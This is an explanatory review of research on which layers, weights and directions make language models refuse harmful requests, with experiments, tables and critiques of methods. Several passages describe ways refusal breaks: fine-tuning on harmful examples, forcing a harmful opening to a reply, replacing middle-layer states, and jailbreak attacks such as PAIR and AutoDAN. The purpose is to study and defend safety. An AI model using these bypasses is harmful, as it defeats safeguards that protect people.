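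They also tested whether the detector would still work after fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer harmful requests. After training on 50 to 400 examples, the models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen before, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The refusal representation was also fairly stable, so the stability is not specific to harmfulness. A refusal direction computed after the fine-tuning still made the models refuse harmless requests, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. The test covered only one narrow kind of fine-tuning.

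## Finding the layers whose weights carry refusal

Probes and steering cannot show which weights make a model refuse, so researchers also experiment on the weights in four main ways.

| Method | What researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Multiply a layer's weights by a number near 1 | How strongly refusal responds to that layer |
| Freezing | Keep a layer's weights fixed during further training | Whether changes to that layer cause the loss of refusal |
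| Removing | Delete a layer and pass its input straight to the next one | Whether refusal depends on that layer |
| Exchanging | Copy weights from an aligned model into its base version | Whether those weights are enough to produce refusal |

### Angles between pairs of prompts

In August 2024, Li and colleagues proposed that aligned models have "safety layers", consecutive middle layers that matter most for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They studied four aligned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and began by examining the hidden states at the final prompt position, where the initial vector is the same for every request.

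They took 100 normal and 100 malicious queries, drew 500 random pairs, and measured the angle between the two states in each pair at every layer. Two normal queries also differ from each other, simply because they are about different things. The measure is therefore the extra angle between a normal query $n$ and a malicious query $m$, compared with the angle between two normal queries $n$ and $n'$:

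$$\text{gap}^{\ell}=\text{average}\big[\angle(h^{\ell}_{n},h^{\ell}_{m})-\angle(h^{\ell}_{n},h^{\ell}_{n'})\big]$$

In all four aligned models, the gap was almost zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle layers and then levelled off. The base versions showed no such gap (Phi-3-mini has no published base version to test). Li and colleagues conclude that neither the early layers nor the base models can distinguish the two kinds of query.

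But part of the gap may come from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues later found that states at this position group mainly by whether the model refuses. An aligned model refuses nearly all the malicious queries and starts its refusals with much the same words, which would make the states for those queries similar to each other and different from the states for normal queries. A base model that rarely refuses would then show no gap, even if it represented harmfulness well.

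### How a small angle can hide a readable difference

Wang and colleagues' probes could already sort familiar prompts at the first hidden layer, where the angle gap is almost zero. Both results can hold at once. Suppose the state of a normal query is (10, 0.3) and that of a malicious query is (10, −0.3). Their cosine is

$$\frac{10\times10-0.3\times0.3}{10^2+0.3^2}=\frac{99.91}{100.09}\approx0.998$$

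which corresponds to an angle of only 3.4 degrees. Yet a probe that uses the sign of the second number classifies both queries correctly.

The measured gap would be even smaller, because normal queries differ from each other. Suppose each query also has a 3 in its own dimension, representing its topic. Two normal queries are then 23.4 degrees apart, and a normal and a malicious query are 23.7 degrees apart. A gap of about a quarter of a degree would be too small to see in a plot, but the second number still separates the queries perfectly.

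The angle between two states depends mostly on their largest numbers, while a trained probe can also pick up information in small ones. The lack of a gap in early layers and in base models is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing. A widening gap still matters, because later layers can presumably use a large difference more easily than a tiny one.

### Setting the boundaries by scaling

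Li and colleagues used the layers where the gap grew fastest as a first estimate of the safety layers. They then multiplied the weights of these layers by a factor $\alpha$ and observed how the model's refusals changed.

The factor $\alpha$ has to stay close to 1 because a sub-block applies several scaled matrices in turn, and their effects multiply. In an MLP with two matrices and no offsets, $\alpha=1.2$ makes the output 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as large. With $\alpha=1.5$ in layers 7 to 12, Llama 3 answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about shooting a smile.

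Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious queries it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also reduced it to 9, so this count could not show whether layer 6 belonged in the range. Li and colleagues instead counted over-refusals, using 721 harmless queries with alarming verbs. They moved the upper boundary until refusals peaked, fixed it there, and then did the same with the lower boundary. Llama 2 refused 169 of the queries without scaling, and the table shows its refusals with a scaling factor of $\alpha=1.15$.

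| Layers scaled (moving the upper boundary) | Refusals | Layers scaled (moving the lower boundary) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 6–14 | 297 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

This gives layers 6 to 14 for Llama 2. For Phi-3-mini, scaling up and scaling down led to the same range, 11 to 15. Scaling those layers with $\alpha=1.2$ raised refusals from 270 to 368, and scaling them with $\alpha=0.8$ lowered refusals to 149. No other range tried changed refusals as much in either direction.

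Li and colleagues attribute drops in refusals, such as the one after layer 5 was added to the scaled group in Llama 2, to dilution. They argue that scaling a layer unrelated to safety reduces the relative weight of the safety layers. Dilution does not easily explain the size of that drop, because adding one layer to a group of nine should reduce their effect only slightly, but refusals fell by 108. Scaling layer 5 also changes the input to every later layer, so it may have disrupted how those layers function instead. The search tried only ranges near the first estimate, so a distant group of layers could have an even larger effect.

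### Freezing the safety layers

Fine-tuning an aligned model often weakens its refusals, even if the data contain nothing harmful. If this happens because training changes the safety layers, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve refusal. Li and colleagues call this method Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT).

In one test, each model was trained on 4,000 harmless examples whose answers all began with "Sure, the answer is". The last five columns of the table give the percentage of 520 malicious queries that the model answered. Layer numbers start at 0, and a depth of 1.00 is the last layer.

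| Model (layers) | Safety layers | Depth | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | All earlier layers frozen | All later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (32) | 11–15 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.8 | 87.7 | 3.3 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama-2-7B (32) | 6–14 | 0.22–0.47 | 1.4 | 58.9 | 6.7 | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 6–12 | 0.22–0.41 | 5.8 | 42.7 | 6.2 | 65.8 | 33.7 |
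| Gemma-2B (18) | 6–11 | 0.39–0.67 | 3.3 | 54.0 | 6.4 | 57.9 | 44.4 |

Freezing the safety layers preserved most refusals in every model. In Phi-3-mini, freezing 5 safety layers worked far better than freezing the 16 layers after them, so the number of frozen layers does not explain the effect. After training on 1,000 ordinary examples instead, the models answered 3% to 10% of malicious queries with the safety layers frozen and 11% to 44% with nothing frozen. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were about the same either way.

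Freezing all the layers after the safety layers reduced harmful answers by 8 to 29 points compared with freezing nothing, so changes in those later layers probably contribute to the loss of refusal too. Freezing the earlier layers increased harmful answers in three of the four models, perhaps because training then changed the safety layers more.

SPPFT protected models much less well when the training data included many malicious examples. Li and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary examples with 50, 100 or 200 malicious ones. With the safety layers frozen, Llama 2 answered 7.9%, 25.6% and 68.3% of malicious queries, compared with 26.0%, 53.7% and 93.5% with nothing frozen. With 200 malicious examples, Phi-3-mini answered 78.8% with the safety layers frozen and 98.8% with nothing frozen. Preserving the safety layers' weights therefore does not guarantee refusal, evidently because the other layers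 can still learn to produce harmful answers.

### Exchanging weights between an aligned model and its base

Li and colleagues also copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers into its base model. This was not enough to make the base model refuse, although its answers improved and included a more coherent plan for robbing a bank.

Zong and colleagues used such exchanges as their main method in August 2026. They paired two aligned models with their base models: RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers), and saferlhf_ultra_sft with Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). The table gives the number of refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts, all of which the aligned model refused and the base model answered.

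| Aligned weights copied into the base | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | saferlhf: TwinPrompt | saferlhf: SGXSTest | saferlhf: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

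In every comparison, copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. A partial explanation is that MLPs have several times as many weights as attention sub-blocks in both architectures, so copying them changes more of the model. Copying the same number of weights from each would be a fairer test of whether MLP weights matter more for refusal.

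In the RealSafe pair, the aligned MLP weights also caused over-refusal. The hybrid with these weights refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the hybrid with aligned attention weights refused none. The saferlhf hybrids also refused none, but that test had only five harmless requests.

#### Layers 8 to 11

To locate refusal more precisely, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. For each pair and prompt set, they started with the base model and repeatedly copied in whichever remaining block raised refusals most. The block with layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. These layers are among the safety layers that Li and colleagues reported for both of their Llama models.

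Layers 8 to 11 were chosen in all six searches, but only narrowly. On SGXSTest, they tied for the most refusals in both pairs. Five RealSafe blocks produced 3 refusals each, and none of the saferlhf blocks produced any. The tie-break counted other safe answers, such as replies with no useful harmful information. In the other four searches, layers 8 to 11 led the next-best block by a single refusal (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). The models sampled their replies with some randomness, so a second run could well change the order.

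Zong and colleagues repeated the RealSafe experiment with 100 harmful prompts. The MLP weights again produced far more refusals than the attention weights, 61 against 8. Among the single blocks, layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals, with 13, but layers 20 to 23 produced nearly as many, with 11. The researchers again chose prompts on which the aligned and base models disagreed, so the larger test shows little about ordinary harmful requests. They did not run the larger test on the saferlhf pair.

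#### Gains that do not add up

On TwinPrompt, the saferlhf blocks produced 3 refusals in total when tested one at a time, but 21 when tested all together. Most of the effect in this pair evidently depends on several blocks working together, so it can't be predicted by adding up the effects of single blocks.

Adding aligned weights can also reduce refusals. As Zong and colleagues added blocks to the RealSafe base model, refusals on TwinPrompt rose from 7 to 11, 16, 17, 21 and 24, then fell to 19 with the last block, layers 0 to 3. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop. Within the best block, layer 8 alone produced 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three prompt sets, but layers 8 and 9 together produced only 2, 3 and 2. These numbers are small, though refusals on the 100 prompts also fell with the last block, from 64 to 61.

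A drop like this does not show that the added block works against refusal in the aligned model. Safety training adjusted all the layers together, and a block copied into a hybrid receives different hidden states than it did in training. The blocks that caused the drops also varied between prompt sets.

#### Differences between the two pairs

Refusal can be transferred from different layers in the two pairs. In the saferlhf pair, the first half of the layers produced 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and the second half none, which fits Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3. In the RealSafe pair, the second half produced at least as many refusals as the first on all three prompt sets, including 44 compared with 24 on the 100 prompts. Much of what RealSafe learned about refusing therefore lies in layers 14 to 27, far beyond the favoured block.

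Zong and colleagues suggest that the amount and variety of safety training could explain why single blocks transferred so little refusal in the saferlhf pair. The models' different starting points may also matter. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a further-trained version of the Llama-3.1-8B instruct model, but they copied its weights into Llama-3.1-8B itself. The copied weights may therefore include all the changes from general instruction training, and a single block could need the rest of those changes to work.

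### Removing layers and editing them

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for safety layers by deleting layers. Starting from a given layer, they removed more and more consecutive layers, up to half the total, until the model gave a harmful answer to a request it would normally refuse. They repeated this for 100 harmful prompts and counted how often they removed each layer.

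The layers that appeared most often were early ones, 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Scaling had given a range of 6 to 14 for Llama 2, so the two ranges overlap at layer 6 at most. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the two methods defining a safety layer differently. Deleting an early layer also gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, so refusal may fail because a later layer can't use that input, even if the deleted layer had no weights specific to safety.

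Zhao, Li and colleagues then changed the weights of selected layers so that the model would refuse harmful requests. They call this method layer-specific editing, or LED. It applies the prediction layer to the states after layers 29 to 31, which tended to favour the harmful answer, and trains the edited layers until a refusal becomes likely there as well as at the model's output. Ordinary training would reward a refusal only at the output.

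The table shows how often four kinds of jailbreak prompt still succeeded against Mistral-7B after edits to different layers. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary replies out of 10.

| Edited layers | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
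| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

Editing layer 4 worked best among the single layers, which Zhao, Li and colleagues take to confirm that early layers are crucial. But editing layer 13, which lies outside the located safety layers, worked nearly as well and reduced reply quality less. Editing layer 26 hardly helped. A late layer has little room to influence the states after layers 29 to 31, so this edit may have failed mainly because of the layer's position, whether or not the layer played any part in refusal before the edit.

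### A study that points to the last layers

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, April 2026) places the cause of harmful output in late layers. The study used mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. The prompts came in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that differed in only a few keywords.

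They ran the model on the harmful prompt but replaced a component's activations with those from the harmless one. Let $P_{\text{harmful}}$ and $P_{\text{harmless}}$ be the next-token probabilities in the two ordinary runs and $P^{*}$ those after the replacement. The indirect effect of component $M$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(M)=\lVert P_{\text{harmful}}-P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1-\lVert P^{*}-P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_1$$

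where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. Suppose there are only two words. The harmful run gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, the harmless run gives the reverse, and the replacement gives 0.5 each. The distance to the harmless run shrinks from 1.6 to 0.8, so the indirect effect is 0.8.

In six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the final layer. The late MLPs had positive effects, and most attention sub-blocks had almost none. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in the late layers, mainly through failures of the MLPs.

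The example with "Sorry" and "Sure" shows a problem with this conclusion. When an instruction-tuned model refuses a plainly harmful request, as it usually does, a positive effect means that the component helped produce the refusal. The measure shows how much a component contributes to the difference between the two runs, but not whether that difference is a harmful answer, a refusal or a word that suits another topic.

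The layer results also do not fit Ganguli and Moraffah's description of the replacement. If they replaced the complete hidden states at all positions of a layer, the rest of the computation would match the harmless run exactly, because residual connections carry information past a layer only through those states. Every layer would then have the largest possible effect. Values near or below zero suggest that they replaced less than this, perhaps only what the layer adds to the hidden states, or that the tokens of the paired prompts did not line up.

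Even taken at face value, the result doesn't rule out safety layers in the middle of the network. Late layers turn a state into particular words, so replacing what they add can change the next token directly. An earlier layer may have little direct effect on the next token even if it carries the weights that safety training changed. It is more interesting that the study and the weight exchange agree about MLPs, because the two methods are so different.

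### Whether a safety region stays the same

The ranges found so far come from one or a few sets of prompts. A region that truly belongs to the model should be roughly the same whichever harmful prompts researchers use to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for several published methods. For each method, they used ten sets of harmful prompts to find ten regions $S_0$ to $S_9$ and measured their overlap:

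$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\cdots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\cdots\cup S_9|}$$

The overlap is 1 if all ten regions are identical. The researchers also used the same method to locate the weights most important for ordinary requests, removed those weights from each region and measured the overlap again. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs.

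| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without weights used for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights, by their effect on the training loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights, by their effect on the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries in small matrices added during training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

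This measure is strict because a weight has to appear in all ten regions to count towards the overlap. Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost no overlap, so even SNIP's 0.29 for the top 1% in Llama-2-7B is far above chance. Many of the shared weights, however, also matter for ordinary requests. Suppose ten regions contain 100 different weights between them, and 60 of these appear in every region. If 50 of the 60 are also important for ordinary requests, removing them from the regions leaves 10 shared weights out of 50, and the overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

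The overlap also depended on where the prompts came from. For SafeNeuron in Llama 3, adding a ninth prompt set from the same source as the others lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, whereas adding the method's original prompts last lowered it by 23.7%. Nine similar sets can make a region look more stable than it is. Li, Su and colleagues measured overlap only within each method, so their figures do not show how well different methods agree. The ranges that scaling and layer removal gave for Llama 2 suggest that methods can disagree considerably.

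#### Testing the safety layers again

Li, Su and colleagues repeated both steps of the original procedure for finding the safety layers. In all four models, the angle gap opened at about the same depth with the original malicious queries and with nine other sets.

The researchers could not reproduce the exact boundaries. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they counted refusals with keywords and with GPT-4, whose judgements agreed closely with a human's. Neither method reproduced the published number of over-refusals for the unscaled Llama 2. For Phi-3-mini, refusals seemed to be fewest when the scaled range extended to the last layer, rather than to layer 15, the published upper boundary.

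They then tried two other sets of harmless but alarming queries. Refusals peaked at several upper boundaries, including layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. The two teams judged refusals differently, which could explain some of the difference from the published ranges. But the peaks also varied between query sets under the same GPT-4 judge, so the boundary depends on the queries.

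SPPFT does not need exact boundaries to work, and Li, Su and colleagues did not test whether freezing preserves refusal. They say their findings diagnose how consistent the methods are, and accept that the methods may work in particular settings. The evidence suggests that aligned models start to treat malicious queries differently in the middle layers, and that training there can do particular damage to refusal, but it does not show that a fixed set of layers contains the model's safety.

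### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Researchers often try to locate refusal so that they can strengthen or protect it there, but work on editing facts in language models suggests that the place they find may not be the best place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined a method that locates a fact by corrupting the input and then restoring hidden states one layer at a time. Knowing which layers best recovered the correct answer when restored was almost no help in predicting which layer's MLP weights were best to edit to replace the fact. An edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the fact, because later layers respond to whatever the edit adds to the hidden state.

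The edit to layer 13 of Mistral-7B looks like an example of the same thing in safety. It made the model refuse many more jailbreak prompts, even though the removal experiment had not singled out that layer. A successful edit shows that a layer can influence refusal after new training, but not that the layer carried refusal beforehand.

A study of insecure code shows that the choice of localisation method matters too. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) looked for the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that distinguish secure code from code with one of five types of security flaw. They trained a probe on each head's output. For each of the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, they also set the output to zero and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the secure version.

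Probe accuracy and causal effect were almost unrelated, with an absolute rank correlation of at most 0.072 for every type of flaw. The head with the largest causal effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Yan and Yao measured causal effects only in the top quarter of the model's 1,024 heads, so the correlation across all heads could be higher. For one type of flaw, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so its ranking by probe accuracy may have been mostly noise.

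When Yan and Yao steered the model towards secure code, steering the heads with the largest causal effects lowered the rate of insecure code by 14.6 points more, on average, than steering the heads with the most accurate probes. Here a causal test helped to find a good place to intervene, unlike in the work on facts. But steering changes the activations that the test had measured, whereas editing a fact changes weights. The study also concerns flaws in code, so it remains to be tested whether the heads or layers with the largest causal effects are also the best places to strengthen refusal.

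## The prediction layer: how an internal signal becomes a refusal

Whichever weights make a model refuse, they can affect the next word only through the final hidden state. The prediction layer normalises that state and multiplies it by $W_U$. Let $w_{\text{Sorry}}$ and $w_{\text{Sure}}$ be the columns of $W_U$ for two possible opening words. The softmax divides both of their probabilities by the same total, so the total cancels when one compares them:

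$$\log\frac{p(\text{Sorry})}{p(\text{Sure})}=\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_T^L)\cdot\big(w_{\text{Sorry}}-w_{\text{Sure}}\big)$$

The choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" depends only on how far the normalised state lies along one fixed direction. In the invented two-layer model, that direction is (0, 1) − (1, −1) = (−1, 2). The harmful prompt ends at (1, 2), and the dot product of the two vectors is −1 + 4 = 3, so "Sorry" is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as "Sure".

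Real models can open a refusal in several ways, and the first token doesn't always determine whether the response is a refusal. For example, "I cannot help" and "I can help" both start with "I".

### Why the opening words matter so much

A language model predicts each word of its reply from the prompt and the words it has already written. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) used 330 harmful instructions to measure how much the rest of a reply depends on its opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

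They then forced similar openings on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

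In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into instructions a few words later, and base models have evidently learned this. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words. Qi and colleagues argue that this is largely what it does, and call the result shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" refers to the position of these words in the reply, since the model runs all its layers for each token.

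To test this, they gave an aligned model and its base version the same harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of the two models at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

In the invented model, safety training raises the probability of "Sorry" after the harmful prompt from 0.27 to 0.95, and the divergence is about 1.07. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones. Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Some of the early divergence may come from general chat training, since a chat model also differs from its base in how it starts harmless replies.

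Qi and colleagues also ran the forced-opening experiment in reverse, starting aligned models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer. As they forced more tokens, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions most for the first few tokens of a reply, and raised its share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates.

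Qi and colleagues give a plausible reason for the pattern. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. When developers reward a model for its own replies, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one. Adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made models more robust to several attacks. Other defences protect the opening itself. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), SafeDecoding guards the first two tokens of the reply and MoGU guards the first five.

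### Reading earlier layers with the last matrix

If the final state determines the first word, one can ask which word the model would favour if it stopped earlier. Intermediate readout answers this by applying the prediction layer to the state after layer $\ell$:

$$p^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_T^{\ell})\,W_U\big)$$

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 under the name logit lens. It gives these probabilities of "Sorry" in the invented model:

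| State | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| After layer 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After layer 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The readout works well here because layer 1 happens to write its signal in the number that the prediction layer uses for "Sorry". Training doesn't require this, because it fits $W_U$ to the states after the last layer, and an earlier layer only has to produce something that later layers can use.

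Suppose the states had a third number that the prediction layer ignores. Layer 1 adds (0, 0, 1) for a harmful request, and what layer 2 adds depends on this third number. The final probabilities are the same as before. But after layer 1, the readout gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.27 for both prompts, although a probe could separate them perfectly. An uninformative readout is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks information about harm. The readout also always produces a ranking of words, even if the state has no meaningful translation into words.

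The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer. In simplified form, it inserts a matrix $A_\ell$ before the prediction layer, and training chooses $A_\ell$ so that the readout matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible:

$$p^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_T^{\ell}A_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

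In the three-number model, this matrix can learn to turn the third number into the final difference between the prompts. The tuned lens applied right after layer 1 then gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95 for the harmful prompt and 0.05 for the harmless one. This reveals the missing signal, but it also makes the refusal look complete before layer 2 has run.

A study that Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports this problem in practice. On prompts that required unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output instead of showing the steps. The researchers propose a Jacobian lens, which uses a matrix based on cause and effect:

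$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}$$

Each entry of $J_\ell$ measures how much a small change in one number at layer $\ell$ changes one number in the final state, on average, at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, so the lens shows which words a state generally makes more likely, now or later in the text. The logit lens is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers, where little computation remains, and diverged in earlier ones.

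### From an early signal to the opening of a reply

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (June 2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues combined probes with the logit lens to describe how a refusal develops. They studied base and chat versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, applied to the state at the last position after each layer. The malicious prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones.

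The classifiers were close to chance on the embedding, approached 80% accuracy after the first hidden layer and passed 95% within a few more layers. They were about as accurate on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and identify malicious requests in early layers.

The result for base models suggests that they represent the difference between malicious and normal prompts, although Li and colleagues found no angle gap in them. It is weaker evidence that they represent "ethical concepts", because the two sets of prompts came from different sources and wording alone might separate them. Zhou and colleagues take the chance-level accuracy on the embedding as evidence that their classifiers cannot overfit, but with a chat template the last token's embedding is the same for every prompt.

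When the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat were decoded into words, the first layers gave meaningless tokens. Around layers 16 to 24 of 32, the top-ranked words were mostly positive for normal requests and negative for malicious ones. In the final layers, these gave way to the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The middle layers of the base model showed no such contrast and favoured the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request.

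Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish malicious from normal requests during pretraining, and that safety training connects this distinction to negative words and then to a refusal. This is plausible, and it resembles the case in which safety training changed only layer 2 of the invented model. But chat models also learn general conversation after pretraining, which may explain part of the contrast with base models. A base model's middle layers might also represent the same judgement in directions that $W_U$ doesn't translate into negative words, which would explain why those words are absent.

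They also measured how consistently a model's middle layers pointed to the same few words. For each of the five most common words, they calculated the share of malicious prompts for which it ranked in the top five, then averaged the five shares. Across seven chat models, this consistency correlated at −0.81 with the success rate of jailbreak prompts. The correlation comes mainly from three Llama models with high consistency and very few successful jailbreaks. Among the two Vicuna and two Mistral models, higher consistency was not associated with fewer successful jailbreaks.

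#### Replacing the middle of the process

Jailbreak prompts remained easy to classify in early layers, but in the middle layers of Mistral and Vicuna models they produced mixed or positive words, including "Sure" and "Step". Zhou and colleagues tested whether this change could cause a harmful answer. They gave the model a malicious request and, for the first generated token only, replaced the layer 23 state at the last position with the state from a harmless request, such as one for help editing photos.

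The share of plain malicious requests that the model answered rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0 to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The change in the first two models shows that the state at this depth affects whether the model answers. It does not show that the positive words in particular have this effect, because the replacement carries over everything in the state, including whatever makes a helpful opening likely. The experiment may work for much the same reason as forcing the reply to start with "Sure". The small change in Llama 2 suggests that a model can still refuse after the first word, since later tokens can use the unaltered states of the request.

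### Which layers hold readable content in a larger model

Anthropic's study of the Jacobian lens tested much larger models than most research in this area can use. It focused on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on two other Claude models. Readouts were noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Abstract content that persisted from one token to the next appeared between about 38% and 92% of depth, and the last few layers mostly held the next word. Zhou and colleagues' layers 16 to 24, at about half to three-quarters of depth, fall within the range where abstract content persisted.

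The lens itself might be failing in early layers, as the researchers acknowledge, so they ran a test that did not depend on it. They replaced a country's embedding in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The model does seem to change at that depth, although the test did not directly examine harmful requests.

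In an example more relevant to safety, the study has a user mention taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and say that the pain has gone. While Claude was still processing that sentence, the leading words 58% of the way through its layers included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose, and "safe" for the normal dose. In the corresponding base model, they included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models differed similarly on other dangerous situations that users mentioned in passing. These prompts call for a warning rather than a refusal, so they do not show at which layer a refusal is determined in Claude.

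An experiment from the same study shows that an objection may appear in the readout without affecting the reply. The researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its reply by choosing an option it had otherwise rejected, in questions such as whether to favour animal welfare or cheap food. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for the forced choice in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. Something similar could happen when an attacker forces the opening of a harmful answer, but this experiment did not test that.

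### The layer where apologies rise fastest

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, turned the logit lens into a rule for choosing a single layer. For each token $x$, they measure how its probability changes from one layer to the next:

$$D_\ell(x)=\log\frac{p^{\ell}(x)}{p^{\ell-1}(x)}$$

They then say that the safety mechanism activates at the first layer where an apology word such as "sorry" has the largest $D_\ell$ in the whole vocabulary. In the invented model, layer 1 raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.27 to 0.73, so $D_1$ is 1 for "Sorry" and −1 for "Sure", and the rule gives layer 1. In the version with a third number, the readout changes only after layer 2, so the rule gives layer 2, although layer 1 detects harm in both versions.

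The rule compares ratios of probabilities, so it can give high scores to very unlikely words. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to ten in a million has a $D_\ell$ of 2.3, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 has only 1.1. An apology can therefore score highest at a layer where it is still far from likely.

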